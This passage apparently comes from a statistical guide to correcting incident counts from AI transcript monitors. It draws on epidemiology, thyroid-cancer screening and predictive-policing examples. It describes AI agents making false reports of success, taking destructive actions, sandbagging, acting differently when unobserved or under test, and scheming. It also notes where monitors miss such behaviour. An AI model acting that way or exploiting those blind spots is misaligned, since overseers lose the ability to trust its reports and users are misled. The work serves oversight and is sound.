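*Utility of Newborn Dried Blood Spots to Ascertain Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* reports a survey that month which found that 14.0 per cent of people in the state had been infected. Every range in the table, including the narrowest, contains that figure, though the dates don't match exactly. Benatia and colleagues caution that the narrowest range would be wider if it allowed for errors in their model.

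### Drawing the error rates at random

A range doesn't show which of its values are more likely. An analyst who thinks a recall of 0.3 is much more likely than 0.1 can include that judgment by using probabilistic bias analysis. The analyst gives each unknown error rate a probability distribution, draws a set of values from these distributions thousands of times, corrects the count with each set, and reports the spread of the results.

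Take the 249 flags for false reports before anyone has reviewed them. Suppose the developer believes that recall is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and specificity anywhere from 0.9985 to 0.9995. Each draw goes into the Rogan-Gladen formula. Here are three:

| Recall drawn | Specificity drawn | Corrected number of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.9993 | 398 |
| 0.20 | 0.9988 | 649 |
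| 0.12 | 0.9990 | 1,252 |

Over many draws, the median is about 500, and 95 per cent of the results lie between about 240 and 1,460. The true number, 600, is well inside this interval. Allowing for chance variation in the 249 flags would widen the interval slightly.

Suppose the developer has tested the monitor on staged false reports, found that it caught half of them, and therefore draws recall values from between 0.45 and 0.55. The median falls to about 300 and the interval to between 200 and 410. The interval excludes the true value, even though the result looks much better, because recall on real cases is 0.25. Increasing the number of draws from ten thousand to ten million would not correct this, since they would still come from the wrong range.

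The flags would not reveal the mistake. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that the observed data cannot supply the error rates, so they have to come from another source. One partial check is to look for draws that give a negative number of incidents, which is impossible. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans, discarded such draws and proposed reporting the share it kept, since a low share suggests that the assumptions don't fit the data. But this check mostly catches errors in specificity. In the example, any recall from 0.01 to 1 gives a possible number of incidents.

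A developer who knows only the limits of the recall must still assume how likely each value is to calculate a median. A recall between 0.1 and 0.5 means a multiplier between 2 and 10. If the developer treats every multiplier in that range as equally likely, instead of every recall, the median rises from about 500 to about 860. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes it as a drawback of simpler methods that they give only a range of results, and presents random draws as the solution. Random draws are fair when there is evidence for the shape of the distribution. Otherwise the range is the more honest summary, and the median should not go into a headline.

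*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* (Wu, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the national figures. It assigned probability distributions to seven quantities, including the test's recall (65 to 100 per cent, average 86), and made 10,000 draws from them. It estimated 6.5 million infections by 18 April 2020 (interval 2.2 to 14.9 million), compared with 721,245 confirmed cases. About 85 per cent of the gap came from people who had not been tested and the rest from errors in the tests.

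Wu and colleagues then varied their assumptions, and the results held up in all but one scenario. In that scenario, they changed the assumption that untested people with mild or no symptoms would test positive about 15 per cent as often as people who were tested. A higher figure raised the estimates, especially in states where many tests were positive. Only one study, from Iceland, had measured infection among people with mild or no symptoms in a general population.

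New York was one of those states. The highest central estimate for any state was 6.5 per cent, less than half the 14.0 per cent the survey found in New York. The least-supported assumption may therefore have made the estimate for New York, the worst-hit state, much too low, though antibody surveys also have errors.

### Misses that sampling cannot reach

So far, we have assumed that each incident has some chance of being detected. Sometimes a whole group of incidents has almost no chance, and a high average recall hides this.

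Nigeria went 23 months without detecting wild poliovirus, from August 2014 to June 2016. Polio is easy to miss because only about 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis. A model based on data up to March 2015 put the probability that the virus was gone at 84 per cent. It also predicted that, if the virus was still there, a case would almost certainly be detected by the end of 2015. None was, but in July 2016 the virus was detected again in the north-eastern state of Borno. Genetic analysis suggested that it had been spreading there undetected for years.

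*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the period with a separate estimate of recall for each of the country's 774 districts. It found that surveillance had only a 5 to 9 per cent chance per month of detecting the virus at the low level chosen as the threshold. At 7 per cent, the chance of 23 months with no detections while the virus is still present is 0.93^23, or 19 per cent. Someone who began with even odds would then be 84 per cent sure that the virus had gone, close to the 85 per cent from the full model. That leaves about one chance in six of being wrong, which is too high for declaring a disease eliminated.

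But the better model did not solve the problem in Borno itself. Conflict had made parts of the north-east inaccessible, yet the routine measure of how many paralysis cases doctors reported was above target in the vast majority of districts. Nightingale and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may not reflect what is happening in places health workers can't reach.

For a transcript monitor, the equivalent of the inaccessible district might be a kind of incident unlike anything in its test set. Suppose recall is 0.9 for the kinds that developers thought to test and zero for the others. A million transcripts without a flag would then bound the rate of the tested kinds at 3.3 per million but would not bound the rate of the others. Human reviewers reading a random sample could find some of the untested kinds, but not those that leave no trace in a transcript, such as skilful deliberate underperformance,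 or those that have not happened yet.

Agents that behave differently when they expect to be observed cause another problem. If an agent misbehaves only in sessions that it believes are unmonitored, the monitored sessions can have a true rate of zero. The rule of three would give a correct bound for the monitored sessions, but that bound would not apply to the unmonitored ones. A developer can't fix this by improving the monitor's recall, because the incidents are not in the records the monitor reads.

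Tests have the same weakness, since an agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work. AI Productivity reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted it was being evaluated in 10 per cent of standard tests, and less often in tests that resembled real use. GPT-5 is several generations old, so this figure is a poor guide to current models. More realistic tests help, but OpenAI acknowledged that this method could not detect sophisticated deception such as long-term scheming.

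A developer should therefore publish the conditions along with the bound, as in "At most 30 per million, for the kinds of incident in our test set, in monitored sessions, if recall is at least 0.1." This is clumsier than "No severe incidents detected", but it lets a reader disagree with a specific part of the claim.

### Wide bounds and narrow guesses

One criticism of wide bounds is that they give little help to people who have to act. A hospital director in New York in April 2020 could do little with an infection rate of between 0.8 and 64.5 per cent, a range that covered both an epidemic that had barely begun and one that had already infected most of the state. People in that position will usually guess the rate, and a statistician's guess, with its assumptions written down, may be better than theirs.

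Manski objects that readers soon forget the assumptions. Agencies publish single figures for infection rates, and officials and the public take them at face value. Manski calls this "incredible certitude". A policy that is ideal under one set of assumptions may do badly if those assumptions are false. In the staged-case example, the interval of 200 to 410 would be more dangerous than the wide one, because the developer would trust it and stop looking.

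The two positions are easier to reconcile when there is a particular decision to make. Suppose a developer would have software rerun every agent's tests if there were more than 250 false reports in 100,000 sessions. The range of 300 to 1,500 is then narrow enough, because every value in it leads to the same choice. If the threshold were 1,000, the choice would depend on whether recall was above or below 0.15. The developer would need an audit to determine that, and could weigh the work of reading more transcripts against the harm of choosing wrongly.

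## Comparing periods and models, and setting priorities

Developers mostly use a monitor's counts to compare one quarter with another, a new agent with the last one, or two categories that need the same engineers' time. Recall cancels out of these comparisons if it is the same on both sides. But developers replace both monitors and agents every few months, so recall often changes along with whatever they are comparing.

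### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

A well-known case of a change in detection that looked like a change in disease began in 1999, when South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme. The programme left out thyroid cancer, but cheap thyroid ultrasound became widespread. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that new diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. The death rate from thyroid cancer barely changed, falling slightly from the early 2000s.

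In *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients to find out where the extra cases came from. Between 1999 and 2008, the rate of diagnosis rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000, and tumours smaller than 2 cm made up 94 per cent of the increase. The share of cases found by screening rose from 15 to 56 per cent. Screening found more than 50 times as many tumours under 1 cm in 2008 as in 1999, while the number of tumours over 3 cm found through symptoms did not change. There was also no significant change in anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare, fast-growing type that seldom goes undetected for long.

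The small tumours were real cancers rather than false alarms. Doctors had started to find many cancers, most of them harmless, that had probably been there all along.

The timing makes it less likely that cancer really became more common and early treatment kept deaths down. Deaths started to fall between 2002 and 2004, but about 60 per cent of the rise in diagnoses up to 2008 came after 2005. A real increase should also have produced more large tumours. Large tumours did increase in the United States between 1983 and 2006, which is why some researchers there doubt that better detection explains the whole American rise in diagnoses.

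Sorting the Korean cases by how serious they looked would not have exposed the problem. About 62 per cent of the increase was in tumours that had already spread to nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and screening found most of those too.

Dividing deaths by diagnoses is also misleading. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) followed 434,228 patients. The yearly death rate from thyroid cancer was 1.94 per 1,000 patients diagnosed in 2005, 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, and 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Much of the early fall probably occurred because screening added harmless tumours to the denominator. Diagnoses fell by 45 per cent between 2012 and 2015, which removed many of these tumours from the denominator.

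If the number of deaths had stayed the same, that drop would have raised the death rate per patient only about 1.8-fold, but the rate rose 3.6-fold. Shorter follow-up may explain some of the rest, since the most dangerous cancers kill early and Kim and colleagues could follow the 2018 patients for two years at most. However, deaths within a year of diagnosis also rose, and the team asks whether doctors now overlook some high-risk patients. A monitor's figures can mislead in the same way. If an old monitor finds 200 incidents, 20 of them serious, and a new one finds 500, including the same 20 serious ones and no others, the serious share falls from 10 to 4 per cent, although the agents are no safer.

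A developer whose flags double can run similar checks. Staff discover some harm without the monitor, such as when they have to restore files from backup. If restorations stay level while flags for destructive actions double, detection has probably improved. The developer can also check whether only mild cases have increased, or also blatant ones, which any monitor would catch.

Another check is to look at something that the change in detection should not affect. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* used lung cancer and stroke as controls. Richer Koreans had lower rates of both and died of them less often. They also died less often of thyroid cancer, yet more of them had thyroid screening and were diagnosed with the disease. For a transcript monitor, the control might be the number of program crashes in the system's logs.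 If agents have started taking on harder work, crashes should rise along with the flags.

### When the monitor changes

These checks can show that detection has changed, but not by how much. To measure that, a developer can run the old and new monitors on the same records for a while. Suppose the old monitor led to 150 confirmed false reports of success in the first quarter, and its replacement led to 280 in a later quarter with as many sessions. The developer also ran the old monitor on the later quarter, and it found 140. The rise from 150 to 280 then splits into two parts:

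280 / 150 = (140 / 150) × (280 / 140)

1.87 = 0.93 × 2.0

The 0.93 compares the two quarters using the same monitor, and suggests that false reports fell by 7 per cent. The 2.0 compares the two monitors on the same transcripts. The number of incidents is the same for both, so it cancels, and 2.0 is the ratio of the new monitor's recall to the old one's. The developer can therefore double the old monitor's counts to put the whole series on one scale, without knowing either monitor's recall.

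Reviewers have to check both sets of flags without knowing which monitor raised them. If they check only the new monitor's flags, the old monitor's false alarms will make the ratio too low.

The overlap must last long enough to give a usable ratio. If both monitors found the same 120 false reports, the old one alone found 20 more, and the new one alone found another 160, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 2.3. With a third as much data, it would be 1.6 to 2.5. The 7 per cent fall is much less certain because it compares different incidents in different quarters. Its interval runs from a 26 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the developer can say only that false reports did not come close to doubling. The 20 that only the old monitor found are worth examining, since they may belong to a kind of incident that the new monitor detects less reliably.

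Each category needs its own ratio. A monitor that catches twice as many false reports may be no better at catching destructive actions. In that case, doubling the old counts of destructive actions would make it look as if they had fallen more than they did.

If the old monitor is no longer available, the developer can run the new one on the first quarter's stored transcripts. In this example, it would find about 300 false reports there, against 280 in the later quarter, which gives the same 7 per cent fall. Rerunning the monitor requires keeping everything it reads, including the results of the agent's commands. If some customers don't allow storage, the developer should leave them out of both quarters' counts.

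Re-scoring can exaggerate progress if the developer used old incidents to build the new monitor. Suppose engineers tuned the monitor on the first quarter's confirmed cases, so it catches 60 per cent of that quarter's false reports but only 50 per cent of later ones. It will find 360 in the old transcripts and 280 in the new, an apparent fall of 22 per cent. To avoid this, engineers can tune the monitor on transcripts from a random half of the users and use only the other half for the comparison.

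### When the agent changes

Overlaps and re-scoring assume that a fixed monitor has the same recall in both periods, which may not be true when the agent changes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, so recall may fall between model generations even if the monitor stays the same.

A worse agent can then look better. For example, a developer might use the earlier monitor, which catches 40 per cent of outright false statements and 10 per cent of misleading omissions, to compare two agents over 100,000 sessions each.

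| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 300 | 100 |
| Misleading omissions | 300 | 800 |
| All false reports | 600 | 900 |
| Flagged false statements | 120 | 40 |
| Flagged omissions | 30 | 80 |
| All flagged false reports | 150 | 120 |

The new agent misleads users 50 per cent more often but draws 20 per cent fewer flags, because most of its false reports are the subtler kind. Dividing both counts by the old recall of 25 per cent would not correct the comparison, because recall for the new agent is only 13 per cent.

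Omissions make up 20 per cent of the old agent's flags and 67 per cent of the new agent's. A shift this large means that the old overall recall no longer applies. Correcting statements and omissions separately gives the right totals, unless the new agent's omissions are harder to spot than the old agent's. Only a fresh audit of the new agent's unflagged sessions would show whether they are.

Such audits have to be fairly precise to settle a comparison. Suppose the developer measures recall separately for each agent, with a standard error of 15 per cent of its value. Combined with chance variation in the 150 and 120 flags, this gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.9 to 2.4 for the ratio of the true rates, so even a 50 per cent increase in false reports would be hard to tell from no change.

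Without an audit, the developer has only minimum figures. AISI, for example, tested its cheating monitor on cases that staff had identified by hand, and it describes the resulting counts as lower bounds. Lower bounds are a sound way to report one model's cheating, but they can't be used to rank two models, since "at least 150" and "at least 120" are both true of the agents in the table.

Comparisons also fail when agents do different work. Transluce warns against comparing models on its coding sessions because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data. One user accounted for almost half of the roughly 95 severe evasion cases. Suppose two models had each handled half of the sessions, and that user had worked with only one of them. If the other 50 cases were split evenly, that user's model would have about 70 cases and the other model about 25, even if both behaved identically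 with everyone else.

The cleanest solution is to give both models the same tasks, as Transluce suggests. If that's impractical, analysts can adjust for task type in the way that the Korean researchers adjusted for age. They calculated the rate in each age group and then averaged these rates using fixed weights, so that a change in the population's ages could not change the result. Suppose two models both misbehave in 1.5 per cent of hard tasks and 0.2 per cent of easy ones. If 80 per cent of the first model's tasks are hard and 20 per cent of the second's are, their overall rates are 1.24 per cent and 0.46 per cent. Giving hard and easy tasks equal weight puts both at 0.85 per cent. This method adjusts only for differences that the analyst has recorded, and each group's rate still needs correcting for misses.

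### Weighting by severity

After correcting the counts, a developer still has to decide which category to work on, and a deleted database usually matters more than an exaggerated progress report. A simple approach is to multiply each category's corrected count by a severity weight. For example, the developer might give destructive actions a weight of 5 and false reports a weight of 1.

| | Destructive actions | False reports | Split of attention |
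|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flags × weight | 180 × 5 = 900 | 150 × 1 = 150 | 86 to 14 |
| Corrected counts × weight | 200 × 5 = 1,000 | 600 × 1 = 600 | 62 to 38 |

With the corrected counts, destructive actions remain the top priority, but false reports deserve well over a third of the attention instead of a seventh. This ranking holds only if each destructive action is more than three times as bad as a false report.

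No audit can supply that weight. Any value from 2 to 10 might be reasonable, and across those values destructive actions' share ranges from 40 to 77 per cent. Keeping the weight at 5 and varying the recall for false reports from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the same range of shares. A developer that measures recall carefully but chooses the weights hastily has therefore dealt with only half of the uncertainty. The people who bear the harm should have a say in the weights, since customers may consider a false report much worse than engineers do.

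Missed incidents may also differ in severity from detected ones. The extra tumours that Korean screening found were mostly harmless, and the 450 missed false reports might be trivial too. If each missed report did half as much harm as a detected one, false reports would total 375 points instead of 600. But missed reports could do more harm than detected ones if they are subtler, because users are more likely to believe them and ship broken code. Reviewers can settle this by rating the severity of every missed incident they find in an audit.

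### When effort follows past finds

Priorities also affect the next set of counts. A developer that assigns more reviewers to destructive actions will find more of them, and the higher count will seem to justify the decision. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop in software that sends police to areas where they have recorded crime.

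Their basic model has one officer, two areas, and an urn of red and black balls representing past crimes in each area. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The chance of finding a crime equals the area's true crime rate, which assumes the police make no mistakes once they arrive.

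If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn never reveals it. The long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and early luck. Starting with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, at 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually spends practically all the time in the area with 11 per cent. The reason is that the chance that the next recorded crime comes from area A is

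(A's share of patrols × A's crime rate) / (the same product for A + the same product for B)

The patrol shares should not be in this formula, but they are, so every past visit makes another one more likely.

This can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour and has rates of 10 and 11 per cent would still send only 74 per cent of patrols to the worse area after a million recorded crimes there. The loop runs much faster if old records expire. Suppose a developer divides each quarter's review hours in proportion to the previous quarter's finds, and an hour of review finds 10 per cent more in one category than in the other. Starting from an even split, the category with more finds per hour gets 68 per cent of the hours after two years and 91 per cent after six.

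Ensign and colleagues also used past police records and estimates of drug use to simulate patrols in Oakland, California, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The drug-use estimates implied that the top area should get 57 per cent of the patrols, but the simulation, in which old records gradually disappeared, eventually sent it all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

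Their remedy is to discount the crimes police discover in an area in proportion to how heavily they patrol it. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, the software should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes officers discover there and only 10 per cent of those they discover in the other area. With this change, the urn converged to the true ratio of crime rates. The remedy also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changes to the program itself, although the predictions remained noisy. An analyst can instead keep every record and apply the same inverse-probability weighting as in an audit.

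The results come from a simplified model with two areas. Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy may fail if the crimes that police discover or residents report don't reflect true crime rates. Monitors have the same problem when their miss rates differ between categories, so a developer has to correct for recall as well as effort.

Comparing finds per hour is a rough version of the remedy for human review. If reviewers spend 90 hours on destructive actions and confirm 180, and spend 10 hours on false reports and confirm 30, the raw count is six times higher for destructive actions. But reviewers found two destructive actions an hour and three false reports an hour. The rate for false reports may be too high, because the first few hours on any category turn up the easiest cases. Still, it's a good reason to move some hours to false reports and see whether the rate lasts. Every category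 should also keep a minimum amount of random review, because weighting can't help a category that gets no hours.

### Dividing an audit budget

That minimum says little about how to divide the rest of an audit. Reading more transcripts reduces uncertainty most where a group is large and its records vary a lot. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for this in 1934, now known as Neyman allocation. It sets the number of records to read from each group in proportion to

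size of the group × standard deviation within it

For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of records with an incident. It is largest when p is one half and close to zero when incidents are very rare. If the aim is to estimate total harm, the analyst also multiplies by the severity weight.

Suppose a developer can read only 1,000 unflagged transcripts. It expects to find false reports that the monitor missed among the 3,850 unflagged sessions in which the agent failed, and missed destructive actions among 10,000 other unflagged sessions in which the agent deleted or overwrote files.

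| | Destructive actions | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged sessions to sample from | 10,000 | 3,850 |
| Missed incidents, best guess | 20 | 450 |
| Standard deviation | 0.045 | 0.321 |
| Severity weight | 5 | 1 |
| Size × standard deviation × weight | 2,234 | 1,237 |
| Transcripts to read | 644 | 356 |

The missed incidents amount to 20 × 5 + 450 = 550 severity points, and this split estimates that total with a standard error of about 110. Reading 500 from each group would give 114, so the developer doesn't need precise guesses. But dividing the readings in proportion to expected misses would leave only 43 for destructive actions and roughly triple the standard error, to about 340.

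If one kind of transcript takes longer to read than another, the analyst divides each kind's product by the square root of its reading time. If a possible destructive action took 4 minutes to read and a possible false report took 16, destructive actions' share of the transcripts read would rise from 64 to 78 per cent.

The rule can create its own feedback loop. The 644 readings will contain about 1.3 missed destructive actions on average, and more than a quarter of the time they will contain none. If an analyst puts a result of zero into the formula next quarter, the estimated standard deviation will be zero and the formula will assign no readings to destructive actions. A cautious upper estimate of p, such as the rule-of-three bound, is safer.

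### Measuring or fixing

Engineers who spend an hour on an audit can't spend it on a repair. An audit is worth doing first only if it could change their next decision and the better choice would prevent more harm than delaying the repair allows.

Suppose a team has 400 hours a quarter, enough for one project. The team is confident that agents take about 200 destructive actions a quarter, so a safeguard that halves them would prevent 100, or 500 severity points at five points each. Automatically rerunning agents' tests would halve false reports, but the team thinks that 300, 600 and 1,500 false reports a quarter are equally likely. At one point each, this would prevent 150, 300 or 750 points, an average of 400, so without more information the team should build the safeguard.

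If there are 1,500 false reports, that choice gives up 250 points a quarter. This has a one in three chance of being true, so knowing the true number would gain about 83 points on average in the first quarter after the repair. Reading 200 of the unflagged sessions in which the agent failed would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewers would find about 8, 23 or 70 missed false reports, depending on which number is right, and these results are far enough apart to tell which it is. The audit would delay the chosen project by a twelfth of a quarter, losing about 50 points, so it is worth doing first, though not by a wide margin.

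If the team had been sure that there were fewer than 1,000 false reports, no audit result could have changed its choice, and it should have started on the safeguard at once. A repair that takes only an afternoon should also start without waiting for an audit. Audits are most useful when the leading options are close, the repair would take a lot of work, and the monitor misses most cases in the second-ranked category.
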